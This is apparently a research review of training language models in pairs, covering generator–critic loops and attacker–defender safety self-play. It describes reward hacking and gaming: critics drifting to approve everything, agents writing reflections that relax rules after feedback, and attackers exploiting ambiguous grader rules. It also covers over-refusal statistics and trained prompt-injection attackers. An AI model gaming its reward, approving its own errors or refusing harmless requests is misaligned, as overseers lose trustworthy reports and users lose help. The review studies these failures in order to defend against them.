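Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the same model answers each proposed question three times with the source document and three times without it. A question is used for training only if each set has a majority answer and the two majority answers match. The matching answer then replaces the proposer's label.

The second remedy, CrossFit, scores each question with a solver that has never trained on a label from the question's source document. It divides the source documents into two halves and trains an extra solver on each. The solver trained on the first half scores questions from the second half, and vice versa, and these scores set the proposer's reward. The main solver still trains on both halves. Chen and colleagues took the idea from cross-fitting in statistics, which makes predictions for one part of the data with a model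 fitted to another part.

| Training | False agreement, 4B and 9B (%) | Benchmark average, 4B and 9B (%) | Extra computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 6.1 and 8.8 | 40.0 and 42.8 | None |
| Repeated checking | 5.7 and 7.2 | 40.7 and 43.6 | 90% |
| CrossFit | 3.0 and 3.7 | 48.8 and 51.2 | 72% to 79% |
| Both | 2.0 and 1.7 | 49.1 and 51.5 | 161% to 169% |

The rate of false agreement is the share of labels that are wrong multiplied by the chance that an answer repeats a wrong label. Dividing the published figures shows roughly which of these changed. In the original loop, 25% of the smaller model's labels were wrong, and the solver repeated a wrong label about 24% of the time. Repeated checking left these figures at 25% and 23%, because six samples from one model can all contain the same mistake. CrossFit reduced copying to 17%, and the proposer's share of wrong labels also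 fell, to 18%, once shared mistakes earned less reward.

A separate evaluator is not enough by itself. To show this, Chen and colleagues kept 3,000 questions and their labels fixed and changed only the training data of the solver that scored them.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B (%) | False agreement, 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main solver | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Separate solver, same documents | 6.4 | 8.7 |
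| Separate solver, all documents | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Separate solver, random half of the questions | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Separate solver, other documents only | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mistakes come from the labels, so any solver trained on the same labels learns to repeat them, even if it uses a separate copy of the weights. Splitting the questions at random doesn't prevent this, because each document produces several questions and the same misreading can end up on both sides of the split. Halving the extra solvers' training hardly changed the result, so the benefit didn't come from the additional updates. If a critic may share the generator's errors, training a new critic on the old one's verdicts would do little to help.

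False agreement fell much further in this fixed test than in the full CrossFit loop. One likely reason is that a proposer in a live loop can also adapt to the new scoring solvers. The proposer and solvers start from the same pretrained model, so they share some errors that dividing the documents cannot remove. Chen and colleagues list shared pretraining and overlapping evidence among the remaining weaknesses.

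The auditor was itself a language model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The true figure will be higher if GPT-6 Astra shares a misconception with the Qwen models and counts a shared mistake as correct, and lower if it wrongly rejects correct answers. Chen and colleagues report no human check on a sample of its verdicts. Still, a constant error rate in the auditor wouldn't produce a fifteenfold rise over three rounds, and its coverage in the last round was nearly the same for every version of training. CrossFit also scores well above repeated checking on the benchmarks, which compare answers with existing references and don't use the auditor.

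### A filter on what enters training

CrossFit changes the scorer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that controlling which questions the pair may train on matters more. In their setup, one Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and as solver, it predicts what the program prints. A filter, which they call a data gate, admits a program only if it runs successfully and prints the same output on two runs.

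Each role's reward can be based on the truth or on the pair's own answers. The solver's reward is either 1 for giving the real output or the share of its 16 answers that match the one being scored. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver fails, and failure is judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations. They then repeated these runs on a control task, a small language of 15 arithmetic and logical operators in which every expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

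| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy on Python (%) | Accuracy on control task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71 | 61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Own claim | Real output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
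| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 14% on Python and 53% on the control task. Every version learned Python with the filter and ended near zero without it.

An agreement reward can favor a wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, a program prints 12. Of 16 answers about its output, ten are 15, four are 12, and the other two are different wrong numbers.

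| Answer | How many give it | Reward for each | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.75 |
| 12 (right) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| Two other numbers (wrong) | 1 each | 0.0625 | −1.82 |

The update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. If this continues until all 16 answers say 15, each gets the full reward of 1 even though all are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward can no longer correct the solver's mistake. Pu and colleagues track the difference between the average agreement reward and accuracy. In the group above, the difference is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. In their unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps.

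The same reward can also teach the right answer. If five of sixteen answers are 12, the correct output, and the other eleven all differ from one another, each right answer earns 0.31 and each wrong one 0.06, even though the solver is wrong most of the time. This probably explains how the filtered runs climbed from 14% to 67% without the solver's reward using the real output. When a program has one definite output, correct attempts coincide and mistakes tend to scatter. But the solver can also converge on one answer when the output is ambiguous and no answer is correct.

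Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. The control task supports only part of this, because true-answer rewards prevented collapse there even without the filter. The unfiltered runs with those rewards ended at 50% and 58%, close to where they began. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the 58% is hard to distinguish even from the filtered runs.

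They failed on Python because the unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so there was often no stable true answer to reward. Pu and colleagues accept that the control task's interpreter automatically does what the filter does. The narrower conclusion is that each question needs a definite answer, and that a solver rewarded for agreement needs the filter on both tasks. Because the filter runs every program, even the pair whose rewards use no true answers depends on an external check.

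Pu and colleagues also found that a better-informed proposer speeds up the collapse. In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver reached false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used real outputs. They explain that such a proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge most easily. Only the speed differed, since both runs ended near zero. On the control task, the run with the better-informed proposer ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%. The finding therefore rests on the Python comparison and may not hold for other tasks.

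In the version with no true answers in either reward, they also let a fraction of the failing programs through the filter. Admitting 5% raised the difference between reward and accuracy on the training data from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but only 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, the score on a broader test that included easier problems stayed near its starting level. Comparing reward with true answers on the training data thus gave much earlier warning than either test.

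One result fits poorly with this pattern. A run with a strict filter for 150 steps and a 5% leak thereafter reached only 48% accuracy at step 500, compared with 69% under the strict filter throughout, even though a 5% leak from the start had done almost no damage. Runs may vary a good deal, in which case the exact thresholds are unreliable.

### When one model writes and marks the answers

The closest measurement for a generator and critic comes from *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026). A 7-billion-parameter model writes a response and then, as the critic, answers yes or no to each item on a checklist drawn from the prompt. The reward is based on the share of items that get a yes. After 400 steps of training both roles on this reward alone, the reward had risen, but the model's accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to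 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse.

They give two causes. The critic starts with the same blind spots as the generator, so it is most likely to be overconfident about the very responses that the generator finds easiest to write. Shared weights also allow training to raise the reward in two ways. If π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) is the critic's score, the gradient of the average reward is

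Σ r(y)·∇π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇r(y)

The first term makes well-scored responses more likely, and the second makes the critic score existing responses higher. Suppose 60% of responses meet a requirement, and the critic accepts 90% of those and 30% of the failures. The average reward is 0.66. Improving the generator until 70% of responses meet the requirement would raise it to 0.72, but so would changing the critic to accept 45% of the failures. If the two models have separate weights, updating the generator can't change how the critic scores responses.

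Another of their experiments helps separate the two causes. With a frozen copy of the starting model as critic, accuracy was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost unchanged from the start. The copy had the generator's blind spots but couldn't become more lenient, so the pair neither improved nor collapsed. A frozen critic from another developer, with 20 billion weights, raised accuracy to 82.4% in the same number of steps.

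Dash and colleagues stabilised the shared model by training its critic role on examples with known labels and on recent responses that it had judged confidently. They also penalised yes verdicts on items from responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a modest gain over 73.9%. The differences between versions are too small to show how much each part contributed.

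A critic can drift towards approval without any change in its weights. *PROVE* (2026) describes agents that carry written reflections from one episode to the next. Typically, an agent rejects a case because the required log is missing, receives feedback that the verdict was wrong, and writes a reflection that relaxes the rule. It accepts in the next episode, and the reward for accepting reinforces the habit. On average, untrained agents started accepting such cases after feedback had contradicted two rejections. Training them to rely on verified evidence raised the share of verdicts that cited the log from 72.5% to 98.5% and cut appeals to earlier episodes from 55% to 2%.

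Shared weights don't always lead to shared errors, though. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, began with a method that uses the most common answer to a mathematics problem as the label. Early in training, most of the rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose five of 16 answers match a wrong label, ten give other wrong answers and one is right. The ten correctly get zero, so 10 of the 16 rewards are correct. If training then moves those ten to the wrong label too, all 16 rewards are wrong. In a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while label accuracy stayed at around 70%.

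Pan and colleagues then also trained the same model to verify solutions, teaching it to approve those with the most common answer and reject those with the rarest. They kept a problem in training only if most of the model's verdicts were positive. Label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Part of that gain may come from discarding hard problems, but the generator's first-attempt accuracy was also 2.7 to 3.8 points higher on average than with the majority-vote method across three models.

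This loop used no outside labels. It probably worked because the majority was right about three-quarters of the time, so the verifier could learn what sound reasoning generally looks like and apply it to problems where the majority was wrong. On a task where the majority was usually wrong, the same training would teach the verifier to approve mistakes.

### Adapting to a partner on purpose

A critic that never adapts has its own drawbacks. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the verifier lowered the generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.2% to 9.8%, and the frozen verifier made more errors as the generator changed. Adaptation should therefore be judged on whether the work improves by an outside standard.

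In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues deliberately adapt a critic to one generator, training it to give advice that the generator can use. To test whether better advice always helps, they first replaced an 8-billion-weight critic with a 32-billion-weight one. The larger critic's critiques were rated higher, but two of the three Qwen generators followed them less closely. For a martial-arts story, the larger critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, motives, climax and ending together, but the generator adopted only scattered pieces. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the generator made most of them.

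A frozen judge sets the critic's reward by checking whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it and whether that aspect improved. The generator scored 76.7 on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, when the critic was retrained over three rounds as the generator changed, and 76.0 when the critic was trained only once. Human annotators preferred the responses from the pair with the retrained critic on 36 of 50 prompts and those from the other pair on five. The annotators had no part in training, so their preference suggests that this adaptation was useful.

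Researchers trained three critics from the same starting point, each for a different generator, to test whether the match between critic and generator mattered. They then used all three to train one generator, Qwen3-8B.

| Critic trained for | Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 72.3 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | +3.6 |

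The mismatched critics were still useful, so what they had learned carried over to a generator they hadn't trained with. But the same generator scored 75.4 with an untrained critic of 120 billion weights, higher than with either mismatched critic.

The experiment tests several critics on one generator. Kim and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would pair the Qwen3-8B critic with the two smaller generators. The matched critic may be the best because it fits Qwen3-8B, or it may be the best for every generator because it trained with the most capable of the three. Testing all three critics on all three generators would distinguish these explanations. If each critic did best with the generator it trained with, the adaptation would be specific to that generator.

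### How to detect co-adaptation

The most direct test for shared errors is to compare the critic's scores with the correct scores on a sample that neither model trains on. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact checker scored every answer while a deliberately flawed one supplied the reward. With one flawed checker, the reported score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another began giving every answer full marks almost immediately, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Near-perfect agreement between generator and critic is therefore a reason to investigate.

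The sample has to come from the generator's latest outputs. Wang's small critic did well on held-out pairs, probably because they contained the same shortcuts as its training data. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* uses a stricter test for its value function. During training, the method checks how reliably the function ranks successes above failures among the newest 256 stored states, and gives it extra updates if that reliability measure falls below 0.9. When the function was kept frozen on one arithmetic task, the average score it gave rose from about 3 to over 80, while real success on the same batch fell from 78% to zero.

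For a generator and critic, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved by the critic is the figure to track. *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (2026) tracks this case separately and reports that it was the most common failure before joint training and became less frequent afterwards. The sample needn't be large. If the share of wrong answers among those the critic approves rises from 1% to 6%, a check of 200 approved answers would find about 12 errors instead of two.

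Cross-play is a better test of co-adaptation when the partners come from separate runs. Partners from other checkpoints of the same run can reveal cycling, but they may share habits that lasted throughout that run. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), 176 agents trained to cooperate did as well with partners from another implementation of the training code as with partners from the same one. At least for those agents, changing the random seed seems to be enough to produce suitable test partners.

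With language models, the starting weights may matter more than the seed. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) trained language models to exchange packets of numbers instead of text. Every system decoded its own packets perfectly, but all 26 pairings of systems with different starting weights failed, even after attempts to fit a translation between them. One pair with the same starting weights, trained on the same data in a different order, exchanged packets without loss. Cross-play between two runs from the same pretrained model could therefore miss a convention that both inherited. A critic that outputs text or a single score is less able to transmit such a code, but it can inherit the same misconceptions.

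A newly trained critic can catch some errors that cross-play misses. It should start from a different model and learn from checked labels on material that the pair hasn't used, since the CrossFit experiments show that a new evaluator trained on the old labels repeats the old mistakes. The developer then has both critics score the generator's latest answers and checks a sample of the ones they disagree on. The developer also needs to check a smaller random sample of the answers that both critics approve, because an error shared by all three models would produce no disagreement.

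## What happens when an attacker and a defender are trained together?

In safety training, the second model is an attacker that writes prompts meant to make the generator, or defender, fail. The defender should help with harmless requests and decline harmful ones, and a judge scores the exchange. Instead of training both models together, developers more often collect attacks on a fixed model, train it to resist them and then look for new attacks. Training both at once should keep the attacker searching for the weaknesses that remain.

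The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. A defender can bring this rate to zero by refusing every request, so it means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to both attack and defend. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt and rewrites it to disguise which kind it is. The defender then answers the rewritten prompt. Each role reasons in text that the other can't see.

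A frozen classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains reward for a harmless answer and for correctly refusing or complying, and loses the same amounts for getting these wrong. The attacker's reward is the reverse, so it gains when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The attacker also gets a separate reward for preserving the seed's intent, and both roles get one for following the format, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. Half of the training prompts go to the defender without rewriting.

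Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages of the two roles separately. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss −1, and the defender wins 90% of contests. If one calculation covers both roles, the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Every failed attack gets an advantage of −1 and every successful defence gets +1, so training discourages nearly everything the attacker writes and encourages nearly everything the defender writes. With separate calculations, a failed attack gets only −0.33 and a rare successful one gets +3.

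A theorem supports the method by showing that a defender at equilibrium is safe on every prompt, as the reward model judges safety. It assumes that an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0 and no safe answer scores below 0. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could use that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

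Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of 36.43%, in relative terms, across 11 benchmarks. That figure matches the average percentage change across all 11 safety measures in their Qwen2.5-14B results, but only six of those measures are attack success rates. Three are refusal rates for harmful prompts and two are compliance rates for harmless ones, and most of these five had little room to improve. The six attack success rates fell by 64% on average, though this figure should also be read with caution because it counts a fall from 2.2% to zero on one benchmark as a 100% reduction.

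The comparison with a static attacker uses the same model. In the table, "own answers" means that training also included the original model's answers to harmless prompts. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Disguised harmless prompts answered (%) | Preferred to GPT-4o (%) |
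|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and own answers | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and own answers | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play produced a safer defender than fixed attacks did, whether or not training included the model's own answers. Including those answers restored the defender's helpfulness but reduced the safety gain. Liu and colleagues report an extra improvement of 17.33% from self-play, again averaged over the 11 measures. More than half of that comes from one benchmark, on which attack success fell from 0.3% to zero. The other ten measures improved by about 9% on average, and a few got slightly worse. The fall from 50.5% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak is better evidence than the average.

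A defender trained against fixed attacks very quickly reached a nearly perfect score on them, but it generalised less well than a defender trained through self-play. The self-play defender started badly and improved steadily while the attacker's success declined.

Liu and colleagues compared the variety of the self-play attacker's attacks with that of an attacker trained alone against a frozen defender, using self-BLEU and the similarity of sentence embeddings. The lone attacker's variety fell throughout training, while the self-play attacker's stayed high and ended 17.8% higher on the embedding measure. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 kinds, a single kind made up 86.3% of the lone attacker's attacks, while no kind made up as much as 30% of the self-play attacker's. The lone attacker also preserved the seed's intent only about 60% of the time, so part of its success came from changing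 the task.

Training against a defender that was also learning wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied, though. Self-play without private reasoning produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including training the attacker alone.

### Two models in a game that isn't zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) changes three parts of this design. Its method, AdvGame, gives the attacker and defender separate weights, drops the zero-sum reward and has the judge compare answers instead of scoring them.

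The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. If a prompt causes the defender to write gibberish, the defender has neither helped with a harmless request nor dealt properly with a harmful one, so an attacker with the opposite reward wins. The attacker could learn to disrupt the defender's language without ever finding a request that the defender misjudges. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender makes a specific mistake, and gibberish doesn't count. The attacker does better when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Deflecting means offering safe, related information in place of what the user wanted.

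The judge compares answers because Paulus and colleagues consider language models poor at giving consistent scores but better at choosing between two texts. One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed prompt.
2. The defender writes two answers to each version.
3. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the defender trains on these choices.
4. The judge compares the two attacks by looking at the defender's better answer to each, and the attacker trains on that choice.

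An attack that preserves the seed's meaning automatically beats one that changes it. Step 4 uses the defender's better answers, so an attack gains little from a single poor reply. Both models learn by direct preference optimization, which RLAC also uses.

Paulus and colleagues also hope that pairwise judging will reduce reward hacking, although it had the opposite effect in DeepMind's debate study.

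AdvGame also generates its training examples with slowly updated averages of the two models, so neither trains against the other's latest version. Paulus and colleagues report that this made training significantly more stable, which fits the earlier results on using old answers to slow a pair down.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the trained defender matched or exceeded the original model's accuracy on general tasks, and fewer attacks succeeded against it. Paulus and colleagues also report the best performance so far on HarmBench and greater resistance to strong adaptive attacks than earlier defended models had. They compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, among other methods, but the two differ in their weights, rewards, judge and training algorithm, so a better overall result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

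### One attacker and many defenders

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and was trained with about as much computing power as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker concentrates on prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's or developer's wishes.

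The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, and only the final one counts. Programs and judge models check whether the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack earns no reward. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so it does poorly if it stops work whenever it suspects an attack. The attackers still learned to earn reward without exposing a real weakness, by exploiting ambiguous rules under which the grader would mark a reasonable answer as a violation.

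In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders, some of them highly robust to different kinds of attack. If three defenders are each vulnerable to a different strategy, an attacker that always uses the same one wins a third of its contests, while an attacker that first works out which defender it is facing can win them all. In one test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to adapt its approach.

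The early collapse conflicts with Self-RedTeam's curves, where one learning defender seemed to be enough to keep the attacks varied. Self-RedTeam stopped after 200 steps, gave its attacker a new seed prompt each time and rewarded it for preserving the seed's intent. OpenAI's attacker may have collapsed because it trained for longer or had more freedom, but neither study tests these explanations. The nine-defender experiment shows that a group of frozen models can encourage varied attacks, so a learning opponent isn't necessary for variety.

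In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The two models might have been cycling through the same strategies, so Wallace and colleagues tested attackers against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version, which suggests that they were making progress. An attacker that trained alone did well mainly against its own defender and was more likely to collapse.

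They also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker. The first was a frozen model prompted to attack, the second was the same kind of model but could test drafts on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests.

This shows that a trained attacker is better for training a defender than a prompted one. It is weaker evidence on whether the two models have to learn at the same time, because the comparison didn't include an attacker that was trained first and then frozen. The work on GPT-5.6 resembles that setup. OpenAI added a set of GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, and had used earlier attackers in the same way for each successive model since GPT-5.2. Across releases, this is closer to training the attacker and defender in turns than to training them continuously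 against each other.

### Should the two roles share weights?

Sharing weights saves memory and keeps training simple. Self-RedTeam needed no more processor memory than training the defender alone, although it took 44% to 48% longer because the model also had to generate the attacker's prompts and learn from them. RARO and debate training also worked with one model in both roles. The skills overlap more in those cases because finding an error in a proof takes much the same knowledge as avoiding one, whereas a safety attacker has to do something that its defender should usually decline to do.

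Paulus and colleagues warn that when the attacker and defender share a model, the attacker may refuse to write attacks. They found that the safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B refused, and say this agrees with the Self-RedTeam findings. For their Llama experiments, they therefore used an attacker with its refusal training removed and a defender that kept it, which is possible only with separate models. However, the safety-trained model refused from the start, so this doesn't show that self-play made a willing attacker refuse.

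They go too far when they also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted must be unsafe as a defender, since Self-RedTeam's shared models became safer on most tests. But a developer who releases such a model also releases whatever attacking skill it has learned, and a user might find a prompt that elicits it. With separate weights, the developer can release only the defender.

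La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. They accept that sharing one model between attacker and defender makes training more stable, but argue that a model attacking itself exerts too little pressure. An update that improves the defence also changes the attacker, so the two can become consistent with each other without the attacker finding the defender's worst weaknesses.

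Their argument rests on how the two roles' gradients interact. Let d be the direction in which the defender's reward moves the weights, and a the direction in which the attacker's reward moves them. With separate models, a small step of size h along d raises the defender's expected reward by about h·|d|². In a shared model, the same step alters the attacks as well, and the rise becomes

h · (|d|² − a·d)

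The product a·d equals |a|·|d| times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is positive, learning to defend also makes the model a better attacker, so the defender gains less. If it is negative, learning to defend weakens the attacks, so the defender's reward rises by more than its own improvement would explain. La Malfa and colleagues describe this loss of pressure.

The cosine can therefore measure the conflict, but a single average can mislead. Suppose the two gradients are equally long and their average cosine is −0.01. The side effect is then only 1% as large as the intended effect. With hundreds of episodes, that average could be statistically distinguishable from zero but still too small to explain a weak attacker. It could also hide stronger conflict on some prompts, since a cosine of −0.4 on one prompt in ten and +0.033 on the others also averages about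 −0.01.

A cosine near zero also would not prove that the attacker is strong. The cosine describes only the next small training step, and the attacker and defender may have the same blind spots from their original training that no update has changed. To find out whether sharing weakens the attacker, developers would need to train shared and separate versions in otherwise identical runs, then test both attackers on the same defenders.

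La Malfa and colleagues come close to such a test with Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the base model and give the attacker and defender separate adapters, so training one role can't change the other's weights. The method trains up to 100 times fewer parameters than updating the whole model. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, it matched or beat Self-RedTeam on several safety benchmarks without a loss of reasoning ability. The gains were largest for the smaller models, and the two methods performed about equally at 14 billion parameters.

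The separately trained attackers also had higher success rates than Self-RedTeam's, by around 10% in cross-play against defenders of the same size and around 15% against the same untrained Qwen model. These results support the claim that the shared attacker was weaker than it could have been. They don't show why, because Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play also freezes the base model and trains far fewer parameters. Comparing it with a version in which both roles share one adapter would isolate the effect of separation.

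Some of the people behind both methods later worked together on *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026), which used separate adapters to train three newer models on attacks that extend over several turns of conversation. On all three sets of harmful goals, two of which the models had not trained on, the trained attackers succeeded more often on average than the original models, and the trained defenders gave in less often. The improvement was reliable in both roles for Gemma 4 and mainly in defence for Qwen3.6, but for DeepSeek-V2-Lite it was often too small to distinguish from chance.

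That makes separate adapters a sensible default for attack and defence. They need little more memory than a shared model, and a developer can discard the attacker's adapter before release. The evidence that full sharing does serious damage is weaker, since Self-RedTeam used full sharing and still produced varied attacks and a stronger defender.

### Do the gains hold against other attackers?

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's defenders against three outside attack programs, which adapt their prompts to the model they are attacking. They compared attack success rates before and after self-play.

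| Defender | X-Teaming (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Every attack's success rate fell, so some of what the defenders learned carried over. But X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, still succeeded at least 62% of the time. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, and whether a request is safe to answer can depend on earlier turns. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only a fixed number of recent prompts can't, in general, be both completely safe and useful. They trained their own defenders on whole conversations, but how well these defenders resisted a different kind of multi-turn attack varied by model.

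The judge can also cause false gains. An attacker and defender can't both be rewarded for agreeing on an error, as the two models are in co-cheating, but a defender can still learn to write harmful answers that its judge misses. Different judges scored the outside attacks in the table, so the improvement wasn't merely an effect of WildGuard's mistakes. Self-RedTeam also worked when another safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, was the training judge. WildGuard scored some of that version's tests, and the defender did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 measures.

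GPT-5.6 did very well against some attacks outside its training, but its robustness varied widely with the setting. It resisted every attack in a 2025 set written by people, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. In the same scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts. On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 defended successfully between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

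The human attackers wrote their prompts before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt to it. OpenAI's comparisons with earlier models also can't separate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks from the effects of other changes between releases. On one difficult category of attack, for example, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The training probably explains much of that increase, but other improvements over five releases may have contributed.

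### Did the defenders just refuse more?

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam can't rule out a defender that refuses everything. La Malfa and colleagues point out that such a defender can also be at equilibrium, if the attacker's prompts are ones on which no other answer gets a higher reward. The pair would count as safe under the theorem even though the defender would be useless.

Self-RedTeam's actual reward discourages that outcome. If its two main parts are worth one point each and half of the prompts are harmless, a defender that always refuses averages one point per prompt, while a perfect defender gets two. After self-play, the four ordinary models that Liu and colleagues tested answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. The share of deliberately disguised harmless prompts they answered fell by 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points. A Llama model whose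 refusal training had been removed became much safer through self-play, but the share of disguised harmless prompts it answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

The standard Llama model, which trained with private reasoning, answered 93.6% of the disguised harmless prompts, while a version trained without it answered only 52.8%.

Training had worse side effects on the newer models in *Reflections and Fragments*. Each row below shows the original model's rates first, then the trained defender's, on goals the models had not trained on.

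| Model and test | Attack success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, AdvBench | 22.4 → 7.1 | 1.9 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3.6, WildJailbreak | 15.4 → 7.3 | 1.4 → 6.7 |
| Gemma 4, AdvBench | 69.9 → 52.5 | 0.0 → 5.5 |
| Gemma 4, WildJailbreak | 42.1 → 36.2 | 0.1 → 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, AdvBench | 6.0 → 2.2 | 21.7 → 22.0 |

On WildJailbreak, attack success against Gemma fell by 5.9 points, while Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts rose by 10.5. Gemma may have become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen's results on AdvBench look more like real learning, because attack success fell by two-thirds while refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than six points.

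La Malfa and colleagues propose treating safety as a requirement and maximising helpfulness among the defenders that meet it. No defender here has zero failures, so a developer would have to choose an acceptable failure rate. Comparing defenders at the same rate of needless refusals would show which training method better taught them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
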